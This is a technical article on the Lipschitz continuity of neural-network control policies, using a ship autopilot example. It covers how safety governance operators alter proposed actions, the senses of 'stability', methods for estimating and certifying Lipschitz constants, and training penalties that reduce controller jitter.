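# Lipschitz continuity of learned policies and the stability of governed decisions

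## From an observation to an executed decision

A learned policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that takes an observation of a system and returns an action for it. Training, on data or by trial and error, determines how the action depends on the observation, whereas older controllers followed rules written by a programmer. A policy is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest such multiple is the policy's Lipschitz constant, which measures its worst-case sensitivity. If the constant is small, nearly identical observations must lead to nearly identical actions.

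Engineers care about this because observations are never exact. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, attribute the rapid oscillation of many learned controllers to networks that react too strongly to small differences in state. They say this oscillation wears components, makes for a poor user experience and, in severe cases, is dangerous.

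In regulated or hazardous settings, the network's output may be only a suggestion. Other software checks it against rules or safety limits and changes it where necessary before the system acts. The resulting action is the governed decision. A Lipschitz bound on the network applies only to the suggestion. It takes further argument to draw conclusions about the executed action, and a longer argument to draw them about the system's behaviour after a thousand such actions.

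### One time step

Consider a ship with a learned autopilot. The state s is the true situation at one moment, including the ship's position, speed and heading and any nearby vessels. The autopilot can't access s directly, so it works from an observation x, which in this example is just the angle between the ship's heading and its intended course. Suppose the ship is 10 degrees off course, but a slightly faulty compass makes x 10.5 degrees. The policy π turns the observation into a proposal, d = π(x). If π outputs 2 degrees of rudder per degree of observed heading error, d is 21 degrees of rudder.

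The feasible set C(s) contains the actions that the constraints permit in the current state s. Suppose they limit the rudder to 20 degrees to either side at the ship's present speed. The proposal of 21 degrees lies outside this set, so a correction step replaces it with a governed decision a, such as 20 degrees. The distance between the proposal and the governed decision, in this case 1 degree, is the decision drift. The ship executes a and arrives in a new state s' = f(s, a), where f represents the dynamics of the hull, water and engine. The new state produces the next observation, so each decision affects the input to the next one, and engineers call such a system a closed loop.

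Miller (2026), in *Controlled Agentic AI Systems*, gives this sequence a formal definition under the abbreviation CAIS, with autonomous shipping as the motivating case. Each constraint is a function g(s, a) that must not exceed zero; for the rudder limit, g(s, a) = |a| − 20. A deterministic "governance operator" takes the proposal, the state and the constraints, and returns an action by one of three routes:

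- Approval: if the proposal is in C(s), the system executes it unchanged.
- Repair: if the proposal is outside C(s) and C(s) is not empty, the system executes the feasible action closest to the proposal, under a distance that the designer chooses.
- Fallback: if C(s) is empty, the system executes a preset conservative action, such as stopping or loitering.

If the network outputs something more complex than an action, such as a route or a set of waypoints, a decoding map first converts that output into an action. Miller also allows for random disturbances in the dynamics and sensor noise, which the simple form s' = f(s, a) omits.

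The definition simplifies conditions on a real ship. It gives the operator the state s itself, while the policy sees only x. In practice both would depend on instruments, so a sensor error could shift the limits as well as the proposal. Miller also requires the operator to return a feasible action in every state. This is impossible wherever C(s) is empty, and the fallback then breaks at least one constraint. The repair step also needs a numerical solver that finds the closest feasible action. This can't be assumed, since repaired actions still broke a constraint in most time steps of Miller's own simulations.

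Those simulations include a simpler correction that Miller calls approval-only gating. It executes a permitted proposal unchanged and replaces any other proposal with the fallback, even when a permitted action is very close to it. If the fallback is "rudder amidships", or 0 degrees, the ship that proposed 21 degrees gets 0. With a perfect compass, the reading would be exactly 10 and the proposal 20 degrees, which the rules permit. Under projection onto the feasible set, the half-degree compass error makes no difference, because the ship executes 20 degrees either way. Under gating, the same error changes the executed angle from 20 degrees to 0, even though the policy and its constant of 2 are the same as under projection.

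This arrangement predates CAIS. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error towards a numerical reward, has used it for years to keep policies from taking dangerous actions. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort the methods by how they alter the action. Action replacement swaps an unverified proposal for a safe action, either supplied by a failsafe controller (gating) or drawn at random from the safe actions. Action projection replaces the proposal with the closest safe action. Action masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses, so it never proposes a forbidden one.

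Krasowski and colleagues' safety check may reject a harmless action, but it must never accept a harmful one. The feasible set that the software enforces can therefore be smaller than the set of safe actions, and its edges partly reflect what the verification method can prove. Miller presents CAIS as a departure from add-on filters of this kind, arguing that governance belongs inside the decision pipeline. That difference may well matter to an auditor, but it changes little about sensitivity, because in either design the executed action is a function of a proposal and a state.

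### The Lipschitz condition

Written out, a policy π is Lipschitz continuous with bound L if, for every pair of observations x₁ and x₂,

‖π(x₁) − π(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a difference; for a single number, it is the absolute value. If the inequality holds for some L, it also holds for every larger number, so the Lipschitz constant is defined as the smallest L that works. The autopilot above has a constant of 2, so a bound of 50 is valid but too loose to be of much use. An operator who knows the constant can calculate how much an instrument error could change the policy's output. For example, a compass error of 0.5 degrees can change the proposed rudder angle by at most 1 degree, at any heading.

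Ordinary continuity is a much weaker condition. It requires the output change to shrink to zero as the input change does, but it doesn't limit how slowly. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, yet moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as far. With a step from 0 to 0.00000001, the ratio is ten thousand, and it grows without bound as the step shrinks, so no finite L works for every pair of inputs.

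Differentiability and Lipschitz continuity are different properties, and neither implies the other. The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it has a corner at zero and no derivative there. The same is true of ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Conversely, x² has a derivative everywhere, but its slope grows without limit, so it has no Lipschitz constant over the whole number line. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that for a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the gradient. For one input variable, this is the steepest slope.

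A hard threshold is not Lipschitz continuous. Suppose a policy outputs +1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. The inputs 0 and −0.001 are 0.001 apart and their outputs are 2 apart, a ratio of 2,000, and moving the second input closer to zero makes the ratio arbitrarily large. The smooth function tanh(kx), with k > 0, rises from −1 to +1 in an S-shape and approximates the threshold more closely as k increases. Its slope is steepest at x = 0, where it equals k, so its Lipschitz constant is also k. At k = 100, moving x from −0.01 to 0.01 raises the output by about 1.52.

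Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained a policy to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. With no limit on its sensitivity, the network learned sharp boundaries where the motor torque, which ranges from −1 to +1 newton-metres, changes sign. This switching is optimal for the task when measurements are perfect, but near a boundary a slight error in the measured angle or speed can reverse the torque.

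Linear maps and standard activations such as ReLU and tanh each have a finite Lipschitz constant, and Luo and colleagues show that when functions feed into one another, the product of their constants bounds the constant of the whole. An ordinary feedforward network, which passes signals through a fixed series of such layers, therefore always has a finite constant, and the practical question is how large it is. Self-attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, has no global constant in its standard form because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

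A local Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works when both observations must lie in a stated region. For x², the constant is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 20 on the interval from −10 to 10. For tanh(10x), it is 10 overall but only about 0.002 for inputs above 0.5, where the curve is almost flat. Kwak and Hwang point out that a single global constant cannot suit every part of the input space equally well, and that imposing one can keep training from reaching the best policy. Local constants are more informative, but they hold only while the observations stay in the region, and in a closed loop the decisions help determine whether they stay there.

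The Lipschitz condition compares observations without regard to time. Kwak and Hwang distinguish spatial smoothness (similar actions in similar states) from temporal smoothness (similar actions at successive moments). If the ship's heading error jumps by 4 degrees between two readings, a policy with a Lipschitz constant of 2 may change its proposal by as much as 8 degrees at once. Gentle rudder movements recorded on a calm day are little evidence of how sensitive the policy is in states the ship never visited.

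### Norms and units

The autopilot's constant of 2 means 2 degrees of rudder per degree of heading error. If a programmer switches the input to radians and rescales the policy so that the ship steers as before, the constant becomes 114.6 degrees of rudder per radian, because one radian is about 57.3 degrees. With both quantities in radians, the constant is 2 again. A Lipschitz constant is therefore hard to interpret without its units, and the constants of two policies are comparable only if both policies use the same scales for inputs and outputs.

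When a policy has several inputs, its Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm used to measure input changes. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared components, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any component. A policy that adds up 100 sensor readings has a constant of 10 under the ℓ2 norm and 100 under the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ bound applies when every sensor may be off by up to a certain amount, while an ℓ2 bound applies when the combined error is limited. In an image of 10,000 pixels, an error of 0.01 in every pixel has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 1.

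Luo and colleagues handle this with a definition that names one norm for the input and another for the output, and they note that mathematicians do not normally write it that way. Published bounds use different norms. Barbara and colleagues bound their networks in ℓ2. They also observed extra robustness against ℓ∞ attacks, which they call a bonus because one norm limits the other only loosely in high dimensions. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) builds on functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ∞.

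Real observations also mix quantities: degrees, metres per second, distances to other ships. Any single norm over them treats one metre per second as equivalent to some number of degrees, and the designer usually sets that number implicitly when rescaling the inputs for training. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) make the related objection that, for a walking robot, a single-number constant has no explicit connection to a physical specification. Their policy outputs target positions for the joints, and a simple controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring of stiffness K_p. If someone pushes a joint, the controller pulls it back, and the policy, which observes the joint, also moves the target. The stiffness the person feels is approximately K_p(I − αJ), where I is the identity matrix, J is the matrix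 of derivatives of the policy's output with respect to the joint positions and α is a scale factor.

The formula converts the policy's sensitivity into newton-metres per radian. It also allows different limits in different directions, so an arm can give way sideways and resist downwards. Shrinking a scalar Lipschitz constant to zero still leaves the robot with the stiffness of the spring, K_p. The robot can be softer than that only if the policy responds to the push.

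### Four meanings of "stability"

A policy that ignores its input and always proposes the same action has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the best possible score. For example, an autopilot that keeps the rudder centered whatever the compass reads has this score, but it will let a crosswind push the ship off course. The bound limits only how much proposals differ from one another, so a policy can satisfy it and still propose the wrong action. Tightening the bound can also worsen performance. When Barbara and colleagues held the pendulum policy to a bound of 3, it controlled the pendulum worse than policies with somewhat looser bounds, presumably because no policy that smooth does the task well.

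One could still call the fixed rudder "stable", but that word causes much confusion because it may mean that either the proposal or the governed decision is insensitive to the observation. The policy constant L_π measures the proposal's sensitivity. The governed decision's sensitivity also depends on the correction step, as the ship with the gate showed. A theorem by Miller shows that L_π also applies to the governed decision if the correction never enlarges differences.

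Control engineers usually use "stability" differently, to describe a property of trajectories. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the standard definition for an equilibrium, a state in which the system remains if it starts there. The equilibrium is stable if every trajectory that starts close enough stays within a bounded distance of it, where the bound depends on the starting distance and shrinks to zero as that distance does. It is asymptotically stable if these trajectories also converge to it over time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains that when disturbances are random, researchers relax such requirements to hold on average or with high probability. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends stating the domain, assumptions and notion of convergence with every stability claim, and it distinguishes stability from safety. A ship can settle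 onto its course even if it passes through an exclusion zone on the way.

How sensitive a policy's decisions are to its input does not determine whether the resulting trajectory is well behaved. A fixed rudder has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the lowest possible, yet the ship drifts off course. An autopilot that brings the ship back has to react to the heading error, so its constant must be above zero.

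Finally, "stability" may describe whether the network's parameters converge or fluctuate during training. *KCRL* (2022) distinguishes this from the behaviour of the finished controller. An unstable policy can halt training, and even a successful run gives no formal guarantee that the closed loop is stable, because standard reinforcement learning does not explicitly require one. Miller switches between these meanings, and cites the convergence of a model trained jointly by several participants as part of the evidence for stability. The Lipschitz constant relevant to training bounds how far the proposal moves when the parameters change and the observation stays fixed. Once training ends, the parameters are fixed and only the sensitivity to observations remains.

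## Estimating the Lipschitz constant of a trained policy

The autopilot's constant of 2 is easy to see because its policy is a single multiplication. A trained network may have thousands of weights, and its constant depends on how they interact. Engineers can test the network and take the largest sensitivity they find as an empirical estimate. They can also prove a certified upper bound. The true constant lies between the two, so the estimate may be too low and the bound too high. In published measurements, the best upper bound ranges from 2% above the empirical estimate to more than a hundred times as large.

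### What the weights determine

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector. The biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another, so the outputs for inputs x₁ and x₂ differ by W(x₁ − x₂). In the ℓ2 norm, the layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is W's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm and written ‖W‖. For example, a matrix that triples one component of a two-dimensional vector and halves the other has a spectral norm of 3.

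The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. ReLU and tanh each have a constant of 1, so a network with K linear layers and such activations has the certified upper bound ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

A small network shows how this bound can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. It has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The first weight matrix is the column W₁ = (1, −1), so the hidden neurons receive x and −x. ReLU replaces the negative one with 0, and the second matrix, the row W₂ = (1, 1), adds the results. The network therefore computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. But each matrix has a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

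The bound is too high because the two stretches can't happen together. W₂ stretches by √2 only if both hidden outputs change by the same amount in the same direction. But W₁ pushes the hidden neurons in opposite directions, and ReLU then sets one of them to zero.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant requires the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Its norm at a given observation is the largest factor by which the policy magnifies a very small error there. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state that if a function is Lipschitz continuous, its constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over all inputs, the smallest number that the norm never exceeds. This holds even if the function has kinks, because by Rademacher's theorem the derivative exists everywhere except on a set of zero volume. For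 example, the slope of |x| is −1 or 1 everywhere except at 0, where it is undefined, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

For a ReLU network with K linear layers, the Jacobian at an observation is the product W_K D_{K−1} … D₁ W₁. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on at that observation and a 0 for each neuron that is off. The Jacobian is the same for all observations with the same on/off pattern. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest Jacobian norm among all the patterns that some observation produces.

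### Why exact calculation is hard

Twenty ReLU neurons have about a million on/off patterns, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An algorithm that avoids trying them all is unlikely to be fast in general, because Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is at most a given number is NP-hard, even with just two linear layers. They reduced to it the problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard. Each corner of the cube corresponds to a choice of which neurons are on, and suitable weights make the Jacobian's norm largest at the corner where the quadratic function is largest.

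Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute the exact constant of every such network in time polynomial in the network's size. Luo and colleagues cite a result that even approximating the constant is intractable in general under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

Both results concern the worst case, so it may still be possible to compute the exact constant for a particular network. Suppose the autopilot reads only the heading error and has one hidden layer of 300 ReLU neurons. Each neuron switches at one value of the heading error, so the policy consists of at most 301 straight pieces, and a program can calculate every slope and take the steepest. In the hardness proof, by contrast, the number of inputs grows with the number of neurons. Several methods also compute certified upper bounds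 in polynomial time. NP-hardness doesn't rule these out, but it does mean that they can't all be exact.

### Estimates from below

The simplest way to estimate the constant is to sample pairs of observations, divide the change in output by the change in input, and keep the largest ratio. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, did this with a million pairs for agents that play video games. Agents trained on blends of observations had a smaller maximum ratio than agents trained in the standard way. The researchers took this as a sign of smoother policies, but the evidence is indirect because the output they measured was the network's internal representation of the observation, and the layers that turn it into an action may shrink or enlarge the differences. Each maximum is also only a lower bound on the Lipschitz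 constant, so the agent with the smaller maximum could still have the larger constant.

Random pairs tend to lie far apart, and a ratio over a long distance averages out any steep stretch in between. If a proposal rises by 1 somewhere between two observations 0.5 apart, the ratio is 2, however sudden the rise.

An engineer can avoid this averaging by recording the observations the policy receives in operation and using the training software to calculate the Jacobian at each one. These Jacobians describe the policy's sensitivity only in the states it normally visits.

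Sampling more points makes a tester less likely to miss a steep region, but the risk can remain high if the region is narrow. Suppose the observation lies between 0 and 1, and the proposal stays at 0, rises linearly to 1 over an interval of width 0.001, and then stays at 1. The Lipschitz constant is the slope in that interval, 1,000. One gradient at a uniformly random point misses the interval with probability 0.999. All of 1,000 independent gradients miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the tester would then report a constant of 0. Reducing that risk to 1% takes about 4,600 samples.

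In this case, the proposals themselves would reveal the jump, since they are 0 on one side and 1 on the other. They would not reveal a spike that rises and falls back within the interval. The problem also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a policy has ten inputs between 0 and 1 and is steep only inside a cube with sides of 0.1, that cube fills one ten-billionth of the input space. A million uniform samples miss it with a probability of 99.99%.

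Testers can also search for pairs of observations with a high ratio instead of relying on sampling to find them. Gradient ascent starts from a pair of observations and repeatedly moves both in the direction that increases the ratio, and the tester repeats this from many starting pairs. Scaman and Virmaux note that ascent on the Jacobian's norm does not work for ReLU networks, because the norm is constant within each on/off pattern and so has zero gradient there. The ratio between two separate points usually has a nonzero gradient.

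Any such search can get stuck on a local peak. Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks with only two inputs, few enough for a grid search to cover the region well. For a ten-layer network, the grid search found a sensitivity of 17.1. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a step downhill to escape local peaks, reached only 5.77, less than the 10.04 they obtained from the dataset.

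CLEVER, a 2018 method that Luo and colleagues describe, is meant to correct for what sampling misses. It samples gradient norms in a small ball around one input, fits a probability distribution with a finite upper end to the largest values, and uses that upper end as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither a certified upper bound nor a reliable lower bound. It would also miss the hidden jump, because the sampled gradient norms would all be zero and give no basis for extrapolation.

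If the distance between a policy's outputs at two observations is 17 times the distance between the observations, the constant is at least 17, and anyone can check this by running the policy on both. Jacobians need slightly more care, because software must assign ReLU a derivative at zero, where it has none. Luo and colleagues warn that this convention can distort estimates. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, software calculates a slope of 0 if it sets ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, and a slope of 2 if it sets that derivative to 1.

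### Bounds from the norms of the layers

The product of layer norms bounds the Lipschitz constant only for networks whose layers form a simple chain. Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm extends this bound to any function that software can differentiate automatically. It breaks the function into elementary steps and works through them in order. At each step, it multiplies the bound already calculated for each input by the largest possible derivative with respect to that input, then adds the results. For a simple chain, this gives the product of the norms again. Many deep networks have connections that skip a layer and compute x + g(x), for which AutoLip returns 1 plus the bound for g. If g(x) = −0.5x, the true constant is 0.5 but AutoLip's bound is 1.5, because adding the bounds ignores the cancellation between the two branches.

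The norms are usually computed by power iteration. This algorithm multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose, rescales it to length 1 and repeats, so that the vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. According to Luo and colleagues, each round multiplies the error by roughly the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. The estimate is always how far W stretches one particular unit vector, which can't exceed ‖W‖, so if the algorithm stops early, the supposed upper bound may be slightly too low. A certificate therefore needs a safety margin or a more exact routine for the singular values.

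The bound also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Scaman and Virmaux give the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, a constant of 1, while Luo and colleagues prove that it is 1/4. The larger value still yields a valid bound, but loosens it by a factor of 4 at every sigmoid layer, or 256 over four layers.

The product becomes a looser bound as the network gets deeper. It is exact only if each layer's most stretched output lines up, after the activation, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the gap for wide layers when these directions are random and independent and each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others. Each activation layer then makes the product too high by another factor of about π. With five linear layers and four activation layers between them, the total factor is about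 π⁴, or 97. Trained layers aren't independent, so this is closer to a best case for how much a tighter estimate could improve on the product than a prediction.

Their second algorithm, SeqLip, recovers part of the loss. At each activation layer, it combines the matrices before and after the layer and looks for the on/off pattern that gives the largest norm. It then multiplies the maxima from all the layers. A matrix between two activation layers contributes the square roots of its singular values to each side, so its stretch counts only once. The |x| network has a single activation layer, and its slope is σ₁ − σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the derivatives of the two ReLUs and lie between 0 and 1. The largest absolute value of this slope is 1, so SeqLip finds the exact constant.

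Trying every pattern is feasible up to about 20 neurons per layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which came within 1% of the exact maximum wherever they could check. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the greedy result may be lower than the true Lipschitz constant, so it can't serve as a certificate.

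### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, analyzes the layers jointly. It uses the fact that a straight line between any two points on the graph of a ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activation has a slope between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by u, its output therefore changes by some amount p between 0 and u, which is equivalent to p(u − p) ≥ 0.

For the |x| network, this property is enough for a proof by hand. Let the input change by δ. The hidden neurons' inputs then change by δ and −δ, and their outputs by some p and q, with p(δ − p) ≥ 0 and q(−δ − q) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by p + q. Multiplying out confirms that

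δ² − (p + q)² = 2p(δ − p) + 2q(−δ − q) + (δ − p + q)².

None of the three terms on the right can be negative, so |p + q| is at most |δ| and the constant is at most 1. The key step is multiplying each inequality by 2, which makes the remainder a perfect square.

LipSDP automates the search for such multipliers. For a network with one hidden layer, it assigns a number λᵢ ≥ 0 to each hidden neuron and looks for the smallest ρ that satisfies

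‖W₂v‖² − ρ‖δ‖² + 2 Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢ((W₁δ)ᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0 for all vectors δ and v.

Here δ is a change in the input and v a change in the hidden outputs. For any change that the network can produce, the slope property makes every term of the sum at least zero. The condition then implies ‖W₂v‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖², so √ρ is a certified upper bound. The left-hand side is quadratic in δ and v, and the condition is equivalent to a matrix having no positive eigenvalue. The search is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which solvers can find the global minimum. For deeper networks, the sum includes the neurons of every hidden layer.

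This program doesn't include the biases, so the certificate holds for any biases, but their actual values can't be used to tighten it. Changing W₂ to (1, −1) in the example turns the network into ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. LipSDP returns 2, because the slope property still allows p = δ and q = −δ, which together would change the output by 2δ. Those two changes never occur together in the actual network for a small δ, because only one neuron is on at a time.

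Fazlyab and colleagues judged the accuracy of their bounds by comparing them with the norm of the matrix product W_K … W₁, which they call a naive lower bound on the constant. For the network above, that norm is 2, twice the true constant, so it is not a lower bound in general. It is guaranteed to be one for a ReLU network if some observation switches on every neuron at once. The close agreement they found on networks that classify handwritten digits therefore doesn't establish that LipSDP was nearly exact.

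They also propose a tighter variant with extra constraints on pairs of neurons, but the inequality behind it fails for ReLU. The inequality implies that if two neurons' inputs change by equal amounts, their outputs do too. But if one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. A certificate should use only the variants with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer. Luo and colleagues also leave out the pairwise constraints when they describe the method.

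On a computer with nine processor cores, the per-neuron variant took about 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000, or about 140 times as long for six times the width. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues divided the layers into blocks, bounded each block separately and multiplied the results. Bounding a network with 500 layers and 50,000 hidden neurons this way took about 12 minutes. But with blocks of five layers, the final bound is a product of 100 factors, which brings back much of the looseness that the method is supposed to remove.

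Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system. They replace the single large matrix condition with a chain of smaller ones, one per layer. For fully connected networks, the bound is identical to LipSDP's. LipSDP was faster up to about eight layers, and the chain was faster beyond that. Their version also handles convolutions, pooling and skip connections, which are common in networks that process images.

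### Local bounds

A real autopilot might ignore heading errors of less than 1 degree to reduce wear on the steering gear. One such policy is π(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1). Its slope is always 0 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But it has the same weight matrices as the network that computes x, so the norm product and LipSDP both give 2. A tighter bound must account for where each neuron switches on.

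Bound propagation starts from a region of observations and calculates the range of values each neuron can receive. Within that region, a neuron is always on if its range is entirely positive, always off if its range is entirely negative, and undecided otherwise. Fast-Lip, another 2018 method in Luo and colleagues' review, then bounds each entry of the Jacobian by assuming the worse setting for every undecided neuron.

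For heading errors between −2 and 2 degrees, both of the autopilot's hidden neurons receive values between −3 and 1, so each can be on or off, and the bound is still 2. For errors between 0 and 2 degrees, the second neuron receives values between −3 and −1 and is always off, which lowers the bound to 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds between −2 and 0. Splitting the region once therefore gives the exact constant.

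Branch and bound splits the region, bounds the sensitivity on each part, and sets aside any part whose upper bound is below a sensitivity already found elsewhere. It then splits the remaining parts and repeats the process. The largest upper bound among all the parts is a valid certificate for the whole region at every stage, so the user can stop at any time. The drawback is that the number of parts can grow quickly. Halving the range of each of ten inputs just once produces 1,024 parts. In deep networks, the calculated ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer, which leaves more neurons undecided.

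With enough time, methods of this kind can find the exact value. LipMIP, a 2020 method that Luo and colleagues describe, computes the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It represents the on/off choices as whole-number variables and passes the problem to a standard optimisation program. Because the problem is NP-hard, the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

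### How far apart the two numbers are

The table compares empirical estimates with certified upper bounds for four trained ReLU networks, all in the ℓ2 norm.

| Network | Empirical estimate | Best certified bound | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 20 neurons each, 2 inputs (Scaman and Virmaux) | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 |
| 10 layers, 20 neurons each, 2 inputs (Scaman and Virmaux) | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |
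| 18-layer fully connected network with skip connections, handwritten digits (Pauli and colleagues) | 13.32 | 13.64 | 25.97 |
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, small photographs (Pauli and colleagues) | 31.09 | 787 | 2,057 |

The third network shows that NP-hardness may matter little in a particular case. Pauli and colleagues' method took 229 seconds on a notebook computer and determined the constant to within about 2%. The fourth network was too large for the same notebook's memory. When they divided it into pieces, semidefinite programming took about seven and a half hours and gave a bound of 1,273. LipLT, a less computationally demanding method, gave 787, still 25 times the empirical estimate. The true constant could be anywhere between that estimate and 787. Pauli and colleagues had trained their networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to keep the constants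 reasonably low, so the gap may well be wider for networks trained without it.

For AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a norm product of about 36 million. Their greedy heuristic gave about 5.5 million, and they left open how close either figure is to the true Lipschitz constant. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still found a trade-off between computation and accuracy. Norm products take little computation but can be loose, and sampling is often accurate but gives no guarantee. Convex relaxations such as LipSDP and integer programs such as LipMIP offer much stronger guarantees but require considerably more computation.

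None of the four networks in the table is a policy. A controller with a dozen sensor inputs and two hidden layers of a few hundred neurons is much smaller than an image classifier, and the reported run times suggest that semidefinite bounds are practical for it. A policy that takes camera images as input is more like the fourth network.

### A procedure for a policy network

The calculation should cover every step from the physical measurement to the proposal, including any rescaling the software applies to the network's inputs and outputs.

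When the inputs have different units, it helps to express each as a multiple of the largest error expected from its sensor, such as 0.5 degrees for the compass and 0.2 metres per second for the speed log. A distance of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm then means that no sensor's error exceeds the largest expected, and the Lipschitz bound limits the resulting change in the proposal. If the available method works in ℓ2, as LipSDP does, multiplying its bound by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 4 for 16 inputs, makes it valid for ℓ∞ errors. The rescaling should go into the first weight matrix before the calculation, because multiplying by a separate constant afterwards can only loosen the bound.

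The next choice is the region of observations that the bound will cover. A box with a lower and an upper limit for each input is convenient, and it should include the readings that faulty sensors might produce as well as the true values. A box is also convex, which matters for any bound based on Jacobians. For example, a policy might propose 0 for observations between 0 and 1, and 1 for observations between 2 and 3. Its slope is zero throughout both intervals, but its proposal changes by 1 between observations 1 and 2, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1. The bound is guaranteed only inside the box, so software can check during operation whether each observation lies there.

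To estimate the constant empirically, the tester can start by calculating Jacobians at recorded observations and at random points in the box, then run gradient ascent from the steepest points. The tester should save the pair of observations with the largest ratio so that others can check it. For the certified upper bound, the norm product is quick to compute and may be low enough. If it isn't, the tester can try LipSDP, then local bounds with splitting. Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers, so the tester should check the matrix condition afterwards and raise ρ slightly if the solution violates it.

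Both the lower bound found by search and the certified upper bound belong in the documentation, together with the norm, units, region and methods. Suppose the search finds a pair of compass readings with a ratio of 1.9 and the certified bound is 2.6, both in degrees of rudder per degree of heading error. The constant is then at least 1.9, and it may be higher because the search could have missed a more sensitive pair. The certified bound guarantees that a compass error of 0.5 degrees changes the proposal by at most 1.3 degrees anywhere in the region, although the policy may never be that sensitive.

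This policy meets a specification that allows a constant of 3 but fails one that allows only 1.5. Determining whether it meets a limit of 2.2 requires a better search or a tighter bound. Similarly, one policy is provably less sensitive than another only if its certified upper bound is below the other's empirical estimate. Retraining changes the weights, so each new version needs both calculations again, although the steepest pair from the old version is a good place to start the search.

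## Penalising sensitivity during training

If a policy's Lipschitz constant is too high, engineers can retrain the policy with an extra term in the loss, the number that training reduces. The extra term grows when the policy proposes very different actions for similar observations. It slows training, but the finished policy runs as fast as before. The experiments below have no correction step, so the robot or simulator executes each proposal directly.

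### Why trained policies jitter

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its return, the total reward it collects in an episode. If the reward measures only task performance, oscillating around a target may earn almost as much as settling there. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the problem in a simulated system without inertia or noise. The policy observes its distance x from a target, and its action moves the system by exactly the proposed amount, so the ideal policy is π(x) = x, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Standard algorithms instead learned policies that pushed hard one way or the other, almost like a switch, and kept overshooting. Oscillation that appeared early in training tended to persist.

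Many algorithms improve the policy using a value function, a second network that predicts the return. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, attribute extreme actions to errors in these predictions. On a real robot, sensor noise then causes visible jitter where the policy is steep. Mysore and colleagues also found that networks are more prone to jitter when they issue commands much faster than the machine can respond, presumably because the machine averages out rapid reversals, so they barely affect the reward.

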